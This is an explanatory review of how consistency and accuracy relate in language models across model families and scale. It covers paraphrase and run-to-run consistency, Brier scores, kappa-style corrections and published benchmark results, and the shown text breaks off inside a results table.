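# Consistency and accuracy in AI models: how they are related across models and scale

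## What are consistency and accuracy, and why compare them?

An AI model is accurate when its answers are right, and consistent when its answers to the same or related questions fit together, whether or not they are right. In an example from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) puts the Democratic Party's chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election at 60%, and the Republican Party's also at 60%. The parties cannot both win, so at least one of the numbers is too high, but nobody could tell which before election day.

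Checking that model's accuracy meant waiting for the votes, but checking its consistency took only the two numbers and the knowledge that one party's win rules out the other's. Consistency can be checked far more often than accuracy, so it would be very useful if more consistent models were also more likely to be right. The evidence on whether they are, and on whether this changes as models grow, is fairly messy.

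Ground truth is the correct answer used to score a model, such as an election result or the answer key of an exam. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth or, for probabilities, how close the stated numbers come to what happened. Coherence is narrower than consistency and means that probabilities or preferences obey formal rules, such as the rule that the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than one. A forecaster who gives both the Democrat and the Republican a 60% chance of winning the same election breaks this rule. That forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrat wins, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Republican wins. The two tickets cost $1.20 together but can never pay out more than $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

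Scale means a model's size (its number of adjustable weights), the amount of its training data, or the computing power used to train it. Capability means general performance on difficult tasks. Scale and better training methods both increase capability, so a result about more capable models does not necessarily apply to larger ones. The computation a model uses when answering is separate from both scale and capability, since the same model can write ten or ten thousand words of reasoning before it answers.

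Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency. Many authors make up their own, some give none, and the definitions sometimes contradict each other. "Factual consistency", for instance, often means that a summary agrees with the document it summarises, which is closer to accuracy.

### The kinds of consistency

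The simplest kind is run-to-run consistency, which is whether a model behaves the same way when it is given the identical input again. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools) that cancels an order on Monday should be able to cancel the same order on Tuesday. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their behavior can vary between runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. The most consistent model took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and the least consistent took 4.2. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat run-to-run consistency separately from robustness to rewording, and they score it so that an agent that fails every time is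 as consistent as one that always succeeds.

A model has paraphrase consistency if it gives the same answer when a question is reworded. For example, "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "*Middlemarch* is the work of which novelist?" should get the same name. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removed the random choice of words from models' answers, so that any change in an answer had to come from the change in the question. The answers still changed. On 12.7% of a set of grade-school maths problems, the older model GPT-3.5 gave an answer to the original wording that differed from its most frequent answer across all the wordings. Yet scoring the most frequent answer instead of the original one raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. The problems it lost nearly balanced the problems it gained, so average accuracy hid most of the changes in individual answers.

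Logical consistency concerns different questions whose answers constrain each other. A model that says Lima is south of Quito should deny that Quito is south of Lima. For probabilities, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to one, and if one event implies another, the implied event must be at least as likely.

A model may also answer the same question differently depending on its modality, for example whether it is typed text or a picture of that text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions posed as text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. The most consistent model (GPT-5-mini) gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7% of the time, and the least consistent did so 6.6% of the time. These figures cover only questions whose text the model could copy out perfectly, so misreading does not explain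 the inconsistency. Most of those models were small and all are now at least a year old, but *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (November 2026) still starts from the observation that models can answer differently depending on the modality.

### Checking answers without knowing the truth

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) consider a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to confirm that the program's route is the shortest. But a tester can run the program again in the opposite direction. If every link works both ways, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A, so if the two runs return different distances, the program has a bug. In their worked example,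 a faulty program returns an unremarkable distance of 34 for one route, and the tester detects the error because the reverse run returns a different distance.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form for AI models. Find a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that, whenever the inputs stand in relation P, the true answers must stand in relation Q. Then see whether the model's own answers do. Writing f for the model and x₁, …, xₙ for the inputs, a consistent model satisfies

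P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

for all inputs. In the election case, P is "these two outcomes exclude each other" and Q is "these two probabilities add up to at most one". Their own example is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team has to survive the group stage in order to win, so the model must give Argentina at least 50% for surviving it. One can hold the model to that without any opinion about Argentinian football.

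Failing a consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, because a forecaster can be consistent without knowing anything about the events in question. For example, a forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question will pass every test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one.

A check is also valid only if P really implies Q. The route test is invalid in a network with one-way streets, and a paraphrase test is invalid if the rewording changes the meaning. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two automatic tests and then had people judge about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement. A few of the apparent contradictions could still be due to the questions.

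People might want to rely on such checks anyway in three situations. The first is when the correct answers won't be known for years. Paleka and colleagues, for example, built 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. The second is when the answers are expensive or hard to access, as in finance, where confidentiality and compliance rules often keep firms from sharing them. The third is when no human knows the answer. No grandmaster can tell whether a chess engine that plays better than any person has valued a position correctly, but an amateur can see that the value for the player to move should stay the same if the colours are swapped and everything else is adjusted to match. Fluri and colleagues mainly had this third situation in mind, and they connect it to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge. Consistency checks are a modest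 tool for that problem, since they find mistakes but do not certify correct answers.

### The Brier score

For yes-or-no answers, accuracy is the share that are correct. Probabilities need a different measure, because a forecast of 60% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The usual one comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would game the scoring system by stating something other than what they believed, and proposed a score that gives them no reason to do so.

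In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2, so his figures are twice the modern ones. He illustrated the score with ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

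Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q.

In the election example, the Republicans won. The model that gave each party a 60% chance scores 0.36 on the Democratic question and 0.16 on the Republican one. Its average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving each party 50%. A model that gave the Democrats 90% and the Republicans 10% would have been perfectly coherent but scored 0.81. One election is too little evidence to judge a forecaster, but the arithmetic shows that a coherent model can be much less accurate than an incoherent one.

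### Three questions that people run together

"Do better models contradict themselves less?" can mean at least three things:

1. Does consistency rise with scale?
2. Are more consistent models more accurate than less consistent ones?
3. Is a consistent answer more likely to be right than an inconsistent answer from the same model?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For example, two imaginary models might each answer 100 questions twice, with only the first answer scored for accuracy.

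| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with two matching answers | 50 | 90 |
| Right among those | 45 (90%) | 63 (70%) |
| Questions with two different answers | 50 | 10 |
| Right among those | 35 (70%) | 2 (20%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 65% |

Within each model, a matching answer is more likely to be correct than one that doesn't match. Yet B, the more consistent model, is less accurate overall. The table doesn't show which model is larger. If B is larger, consistency rises with scale while accuracy falls, and if A is larger, the reverse is true. The opposite case is also possible. Suppose A is right on 60% of its questions and B on 90%, whether or not an answer matches. Then the more consistent model is more accurate, but within each model a matching answer is no more likely to be correct than any other.

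This problem is well known in statistics. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, discuss speed and accuracy in mental tests. People who respond faster tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when they speed up.

Mehta's data contain a milder example. Llama 3.1 70B was right 73.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 72.2%, although Llama varied more between runs (4.2 action sequences per question against 3.2). A gap of 1.5 points on 200 questions is too small to show that Llama is more accurate, but Gemini still did not score higher despite being more consistent. The other two models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were both more consistent and more accurate than Llama and Gemini. The link between consistency and accuracy was much clearer within each model. Gemini was right on 86.5% of the questions it approached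 in at most two ways and on 41.2% of those it approached in four or more. For Llama the figures were 82.3% and 64.7%.

Studies usually report comparisons between models as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 when one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and near 0 when there is no straight-line trend. Spearman's coefficient uses only the rank order, so it is also 1 when the two quantities always rise together but along a curve. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, shows such a curve for which Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78.

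The sign of a correlation between consistency and accuracy depends on whether high or low scores are better on each measure. Paleka and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between some inconsistency measures and the Brier score. Lower is better on both, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The size of a correlation can also mislead, because with only a dozen or so models, one or two extreme ones can produce most of it. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25 because very inaccurate forecasters that are also inconsistent would have inflated the correlation.

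Across models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy can also be absent or negative. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found no clear positive relation on medical questions, but it compared only a few small models, so this is weak evidence that none exists. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten frontier models were consistent with their own work. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-validated clinical mistakes. Susceptibility to known mistakes is narrower than general accuracy, but the result shows that the more consistent model is not always the safer choice.

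The evidence looks better for single answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put many variants of finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. By their counts, highly consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time and the rest about 34%. But roughly nine in ten answers were highly consistent, so they included 60% of the errors. Many were systematic errors, which a model makes the same way each time, so repeating the question won't reveal them.

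Consistency and correctness are linked partly because easy questions get answers that are both consistent and correct. When Mehta compared only easy questions, Gemini's gap shrank from 45 points to 16.5, and Claude's disappeared. The reason for the link need not concern someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent, because more consistent answers do not make a hard question easy.

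## How much consistency does accuracy guarantee, and how can the two be measured apart?

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is plain arithmetic. Suppose a model gets two wordings of each question, and is right a fraction a of the time on each. Whenever its two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Each answer is wrong 1 − a of the time, so at least one of the two is wrong at most 2(1 − a) of the time. Therefore

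disagreement ≤ 2(1 − a).

A model with 95% accuracy can contradict itself on at most 10% of the questions. At 60% accuracy the limit is 80%, and at 50% or below there is no limit. So when a very accurate model is consistent, its accuracy guarantees some of that consistency.

Consistency does not guarantee any accuracy. A model that answers "Sydney" to every wording of "What is the capital of Australia?" is perfectly consistent but always wrong.

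The bound still lets us put an upper limit on a model's accuracy without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how often its answers disagree. If paired answers differ 30% of the time, the model's average accuracy cannot be above 85%. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used the same logic on sets of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) whose predictions have to obey logical constraints. To estimate accuracy rather than only limit it, they also had to assume that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets, but the assumption fails when the classifiers share a systematic error.

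More wordings allow more disagreement. With k wordings, the chance of at least one conflict can be as high as k(1 − a), which is 50% for ten wordings at 95% accuracy. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 grade-school maths problems with about eight paraphrases each. It solved 94% of the problems in their original wording. Its result on the original wording differed from its most common result on 3% of the problems, but its results were not all the same on 15%. Both percentages fairly describe the same model's inconsistency, so it makes little sense to compare figures from studies that measure inconsistency differently.

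### Why very weak models can look consistent

On yes-or-no questions two wrong answers must match, so the answers differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* gives an exact relation for this case. That paper (2020) is about pairs of classifiers, but the algebra is the same for two wordings:

share of questions with both answers wrong = average error − ½ × disagreement.

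If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its answers to two wordings of a question differ 10% of the time, it gets both wordings wrong on 15% of the questions. If its answers differ 40% of the time, the maximum possible at that error rate, it never gets both wrong.

Real models usually fall well short of the bound. A natural comparison is a model whose errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one wording makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. Such a model disagrees with itself 2a(1 − a) of the time on yes-or-no questions.

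| Accuracy | Most disagreement possible | Disagreement if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% |

The bottom rows mirror the top ones, so a model that is nearly always wrong looks just as consistent as one that is nearly always right. Few models get 95% of yes-or-no questions wrong, since guessing gets half right, but the same thing happens on open questions if researchers record only whether each answer was right. A model with 5% accuracy on hard trivia will be marked wrong twice on most questions, even if it names a different wrong person each time.

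*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, notes that raw agreement between two observers "mostly restates accuracy". If both are 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree 90.5% of the time.

Weak models can also be consistent by always choosing the same option number. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six wordings of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The relation between accuracy and consistency was U-shaped, with a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion weights and +0.79 among larger models. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%. Each of them probably chose the same option number for every question, which would explain the scores, since the options stayed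 in the same order throughout. That would make these models perfectly consistent without their having understood anything.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, tried to separate consistency from accuracy. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems, each problem having two possible answers. In one problem, a model reads that a woman is bowling and has to say whether "the ball falls in the gutter first" makes it more or less likely that she gets a strike.

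Their measure P_C is the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the model's accuracy across the paraphrases of one problem, then

P_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ).

P_C partly depends on accuracy, as Srikanth and colleagues point out. It cannot fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, the minimum is 0.68, which occurs when the model gets four out of five paraphrases right on every problem. P_C is 1 if the model instead gets every paraphrase right on 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest.

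They therefore also calculate how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the total variance is A(1 − A). Part of it comes from some problems being harder than others, and the rest comes from different wordings of the same problem, which contributes the average of θ(1 − θ). Dividing that by the total gives

share of variance due to wording = (1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A)).

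Suppose P_C is 0.9. The share is then 0.1/0.18, or 56%, for a model with 90% accuracy, and 0.1/0.42, or 24%, for a model with 70% accuracy. Both models switch between right and wrong equally often, but the more accurate model would correct half of its wrong answers if the problem were worded the other way. The less accurate model would correct only a sixth, and would get the rest wrong on both wordings.

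The correction changes how real models compare. On the bowling-style problems, RoBERTa (a 2019 language model that Srikanth and colleagues trained for the task) had 84.6% accuracy and a P_C of 90.1%. A small version of GPT-3 had 51.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and a P_C of 88.0%. By the formula, wording accounts for 38% of the variance for RoBERTa but only 24% for GPT-3, so the less accurate model is rated less sensitive to wording. On another of the tasks, an even simpler model that looks only at words and short phrases had 52.4% accuracy and a P_C of 100%, so wording accounts for none of its variance. These models are old, but the same thing could happen with new ones.

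### Correcting for chance

One minus the variance share is a much older statistic, kappa, computed on whether answers are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement here is how often the two wordings would get the same mark if the errors were independent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) lists several measures, including Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, that share this formula but define expected agreement differently. The method also applies beyond paraphrases. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses Fleiss' kappa to check whether a model solves the same maths problems in different languages, not just the same number of them. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error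 that comes from variation between runs, uses a similar division.

Kappa removes the automatic advantage of accurate models, but when accuracy is very high, a few answers can change it a lot. If a model answers 200 questions in two wordings and gets two wrong in each, it is 99% accurate. Its kappa is 1 if the two wordings share both mistakes, 0.49 if they share one, and slightly below zero if they share none. The middle case has a disagreement rate of only 1%, yet its kappa is lower than the 0.76 of the model above with 70% accuracy and 10% disagreement. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) leaves out Fleiss' kappa because of a known paradox of this kind. It reports raw agreement with a separate score for task performance, since a model that gives every question the same label would have perfect agreement.

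The right measure depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two models probably cares how often a patient's answer would change with the wording, which raw disagreement measures. A researcher asking whether larger models are more consistent than their accuracy guarantees needs something like kappa.

### Is the agent-reliability score independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and score an agent's outcome consistency as

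average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

The score distinguishes well between agents with equal accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on each task scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

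The claim that the score is independent of accuracy is wrong when accuracy varies. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the score cannot be below (2A − 1)². If an agent improves from a 50% to a 90% chance of success on every task, this minimum and its consistency score both rise from 0 to 0.64, although its errors are as unpredictable as its accuracy allows in both cases. The formula is 2 × P_C − 1 with runs in place of paraphrases, so the score depends on accuracy in the same way as P_C.

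Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic benchmarks. However, the minimum consistency that accuracy guarantees rises long before accuracy reaches 100%. Their stronger argument is that two agents with the same accuracy can have very different reliability. This is a good reason to compare agents at the same accuracy, or to adjust for the expected level of consistency, as kappa does.

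An earlier version of Rabanser and colleagues' formula divided the variance of each task's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate. For pass-or-fail results, the two differ only by a constant factor. Every task with mixed results would therefore get the same score, whether the agent succeeded once in five runs or three times. Rabanser and colleagues have since replaced the formula, after readers spotted a mistake in the calculation.

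### Counting only correct answers

Another approach is to give no credit for being consistently wrong, as Faghih and colleagues do with two measures. Their flip rate is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording for which the model's most frequent answer across the wordings is wrong. Their "reliable capability" is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording.

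Both measures avoid rewarding a model for repeating its mistakes, but they still depend on accuracy. If a model has the same accuracy, a, on two wordings, the share of its right answers that become wrong on the second can be at most (1 − a)/a, which is 5% at 95% accuracy and 67% at 60%. A model also can't be right on every wording more often than it is right on any one of them. Flip rates also include some changes due to chance. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will, on average, lose half of their right answers when they toss again but gain as many new ones, so their accuracy stays the same.

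Here is how the measures treat three imaginary models that answer yes-or-no questions in two wordings, where half of the correct answers are yes.

| | Always says yes | Makes independent errors | Mostly repeats its errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Same answer to both wordings | 100% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Share of variance due to wording | 0% | 100% | 24% |
| Average of (2p − 1)² | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
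| Right answers lost on rewording | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Right on both wordings | 50% | 90% | 65% |

The model that always says yes scores perfectly on four of the five measures listed below accuracy. Only the last of the five ranks the 95% model first, and it mostly measures accuracy. The 95% model scores very poorly on variance share because all of its few errors depend on the wording. It seems unlikely that any single number could rank these models well for every purpose.

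### Empty consistency

A model that always says yes shows what could be called empty consistency, because it passes the test without using any knowledge of the subject. So does a forecaster that says 50% to everything. It passes the negation test and every paraphrase test, and it obeys the rule that the chances of "A and B" and "A or B" must add up to the chance of A plus the chance of B. It fails if three candidates are running for one office, because its probabilities then add up to 150% and a bettor could make a guaranteed profit. A wider range of tests therefore makes empty consistency harder but not impossible. A forecaster that gives each of the three candidates a one-third chance is coherent even if it knows nothing about the election.

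A model can also be consistent by refusing to answer almost every question. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B declined 96–97% of the questions and got less than 1% right. Their grade on the original wording differed from their most frequent grade on only 1.8% and 2.6% of questions, respectively. For GPT-4.1, which answered most questions and got 38% right, the figure was 13.9%.

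Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, built a test to detect this. They used 204 examples from FOLIO, a logic benchmark that supplies premises, a conclusion and the negation of that conclusion. In one example, the premises are that all mammals are warm-blooded, no reptiles are warm-blooded, and a gecko is a reptile. The model must answer YES or NO when asked whether "a gecko is a mammal" follows, and again when asked separately whether its negation follows. Mohammad and Hasan measured the probability the model gave to YES as opposed to NO, rather than sampling answers.

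These two probabilities are p and q. A model contradicts itself if it answers YES both to whether a statement follows and to whether its negation does, so the violation is the amount by which p + q exceeds 1. Mohammad and Hasan call p + q the commitment. If the commitment is 1 or less, the violation is zero whatever the premises are. For example, a model that gives YES a probability of 50% on both questions has no violation, and neither does one that gives it 1% on both. They also convert each pair of probabilities into a verdict of true, false or uncertain, and call the share of true and false verdicts the coverage. A verdict is true or false only if one probability is at least 60% and exceeds the other by at least 10 points.

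They compared two sizes of model in each of two families:

| Model | Mean commitment | Mean violation | Coverage | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.17 | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 7% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.13 | 40% | 34% |

The larger model in each pair looks far more coherent when judged by violations alone, but it is slightly less accurate and commits to an answer much less often. Mohammad and Hasan conclude that these larger models may have learned to hedge rather than to reason better.

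That may be right for Qwen, but low commitment is sometimes correct. In 62 of the 204 examples, neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. The correct verdict is then "uncertain", and the right response is NO to both questions. A perfect reasoner would therefore have a mean commitment of about 0.70 and a coverage of 70%. The problem with Qwen2.5 3B is that it answered NO to both questions almost regardless of the example. It committed on 6% of the true conclusions, 8% of the false ones and 3% of the uncertain ones.

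Some of the reported figures also can't be correct. Llama 3.2 1B is reported to have violations on 82.1% of examples and a mean violation of 0.284 over all examples. Since the commitment on each violating example is 1 plus the violation, the mean commitment must be at least 1.105, but the paper gives 0.841. Qwen2.5 3B's reported accuracy is slightly too high for its coverage. It was right on 80% of the 15 examples where it committed, so even if it was also right on all 62 uncertain examples, its accuracy could not exceed 36.3%. The two Llama models differ in release as well as size. Comparing them therefore gives very weak evidence that larger models hedge more, and all of these models are tiny by current standards. A model of any size can still lower its violations by committing to less, because this follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on these results.

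### What to report beside consistency

Reporting average consistency and average accuracy on the same questions is not enough, as the table of imaginary models shows. Publishing how often each combination of answers occurred would be more useful. For two wordings, that means the share of questions where the model was right on both, right on one, wrong twice with the same answer, wrong twice with different answers, or declined at least once. Readers could then calculate P_C, kappa or the flip rate. They could also tell whether a model's wrong answers come from a stable false belief or are made up, which scores of "right" and "wrong" don't show.

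Evaluations should report how often a model declines separately for questions it could have answered and questions it couldn't. Otherwise a properly cautious model looks the same as one that avoids everything. For probability forecasts, evaluations should likewise report both the Brier score and how much the forecasts vary between questions, which is zero for a forecaster who always says 50%.

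## Do larger models answer reworded questions more consistently?

Researchers first measured this consistency on models that fill in blanks. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a test in which several sentence templates express the same fact. For example, a consistent model completes "*Homeland* originally aired on" and "*Homeland* premiered on" with the same television network. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker.

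Elazar and colleagues scored consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. For each subject, they compared the model's answers to every pair of templates and counted how often the two matched. Eight templates make 28 pairs, so a model that gives one answer to seven templates and a different answer to the eighth gets 21 matches, or 75%.

The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1% for consistency. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but it chose Madagascar when the template was "is native to" and Luxembourg for "is a …-born person". These scores are low given that the models could only choose from a list of plausible answers for each relation. A baseline that always gives the most common answer scores 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy.

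In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on larger models after removing about 1,300 ambiguous entries, such as a games console listed with two makers. In both studies, the larger model in each family was more consistent.

| Smaller and larger model | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
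| BERT, base and large | 58.5% → 61.1% | 45.8% → 48.1% |
| RoBERTa, base and large | 52.1% → 56.3% | 39.0% → 43.2% |
| ALBERT, base and xxlarge | 49.8% → 52.1% | 29.8% → 41.7% |
| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion weights | 67% → 71% | 67% → 75% |
| Atlas, 330 and 880 million weights | 74% → 77% | 80% → 81% |

Larger models answer reworded questions more consistently, but the gains are small. The larger version of ALBERT was 12 points more accurate than the smaller one but only 2 points more consistent, and a LLaMA model with nine times as many weights as a smaller one was 4 points more consistent. In Hagström and colleagues' figures, consistency seems to rise steadily, by about one point each time a model doubles in size, although they describe the pattern as diminishing returns. Each doubling does add more weights than the last.

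For this kind of question, looking things up helped far more than scale did. Atlas has a tiny fraction of LLaMA's weights but did better because it looks up Wikipedia passages before answering. Without the passages, the smaller Atlas model's consistency fell from 74% to 60%, although it was never adapted to work without them.

### A result that seems to disagree

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) reported in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* that consistency and accuracy don't correlate. They had models write free-form answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and used a second model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing.

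Among four OPT models, consistency was 27.7% for the smallest (125 million weights), 17.1% for the next smallest and 37.6% for the largest (2.7 billion weights). Accuracy, measured by word overlap with reference answers, fell from 40.0% for the smallest to 35.2% for the largest. This drop is an example of inverse scaling, where a measured quality gets worse as models grow, possibly because larger models learn popular misconceptions more thoroughly and so repeat them more reliably.

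However, the lack of correlation was found within a single model, the largest OPT, whose more consistent answers were no more accurate than its other answers (correlations between −0.25 and 0.11). That doesn't show whether more consistent models are more accurate than less consistent ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had the highest consistency (62.2%) and accuracy (59.0%), though Raj and colleagues tested it on only 100 questions.

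### Thirteen newer models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, which is grade-school level, and the harder MATH-500). They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases, giving it a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone", and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and another model checked that the two implied each other.

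The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most frequent grade across all wordings. It reached 23%, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades across wordings. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy was 16.9% whether calculated from the grades for the original wording or from the most frequent grades.

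Six of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and range from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of size.

| Qwen3 model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch | MATH-500 mismatch | TruthfulQA mismatch | SimpleQA mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% | 23.1% | 21.8% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 20.3% |
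| 8B | 93.2% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| 32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 15.0% |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the mismatch rate falls from 18% for the smallest model to about 10% for the largest. All of that improvement occurs between the smallest model and the one with 14 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight model is slightly worse than the 14-billion-weight model on three of the four benchmarks.

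Some of this improvement follows from higher accuracy, which limits how often answers can disagree. Faghih and colleagues also report how often two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different grades. This is enough to calculate the share of variance due to wording, a measure that Srikanth and colleagues devised. On GSM8K, that share is between 46% and 49% for all six models, with no trend, though each share could be off by a few points because the published figures are rounded. The larger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes depend on the wording about as much as the smaller models' mistakes do.

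On MATH-500, the share is 26–31% for the three smallest models and 14–23% for the three largest. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to wording than their accuracy alone would imply, but this comparison uses fewer than 150 questions.

Size matters less for consistency when the models come from different families or releases. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) kept the questions fixed and reworded the instructions around them, such as how the prompt asked for a letter as the answer. Consistency and accuracy generally rose together across nine models, but there were many exceptions. Llama 3 70B was slightly less consistent on maths problems than Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about a ninth of its size. On a hard multiple-choice test, better training made Llama 70B more accurate but no more consistent. Version 3.1 scored 6.6 points higher than version 3.0 on accuracy,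 while consistency was about the same (70.8% for version 3.1 and 72% for version 3.0).

### Right at least once, or right every time

Besides the questions that a model gets right in every wording, Faghih and colleagues counted those it gets right in at least one. These are the results for TruthfulQA:

| Model | Right in every wording | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one wording |
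| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.5% | 20.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.9% | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 44.1% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |

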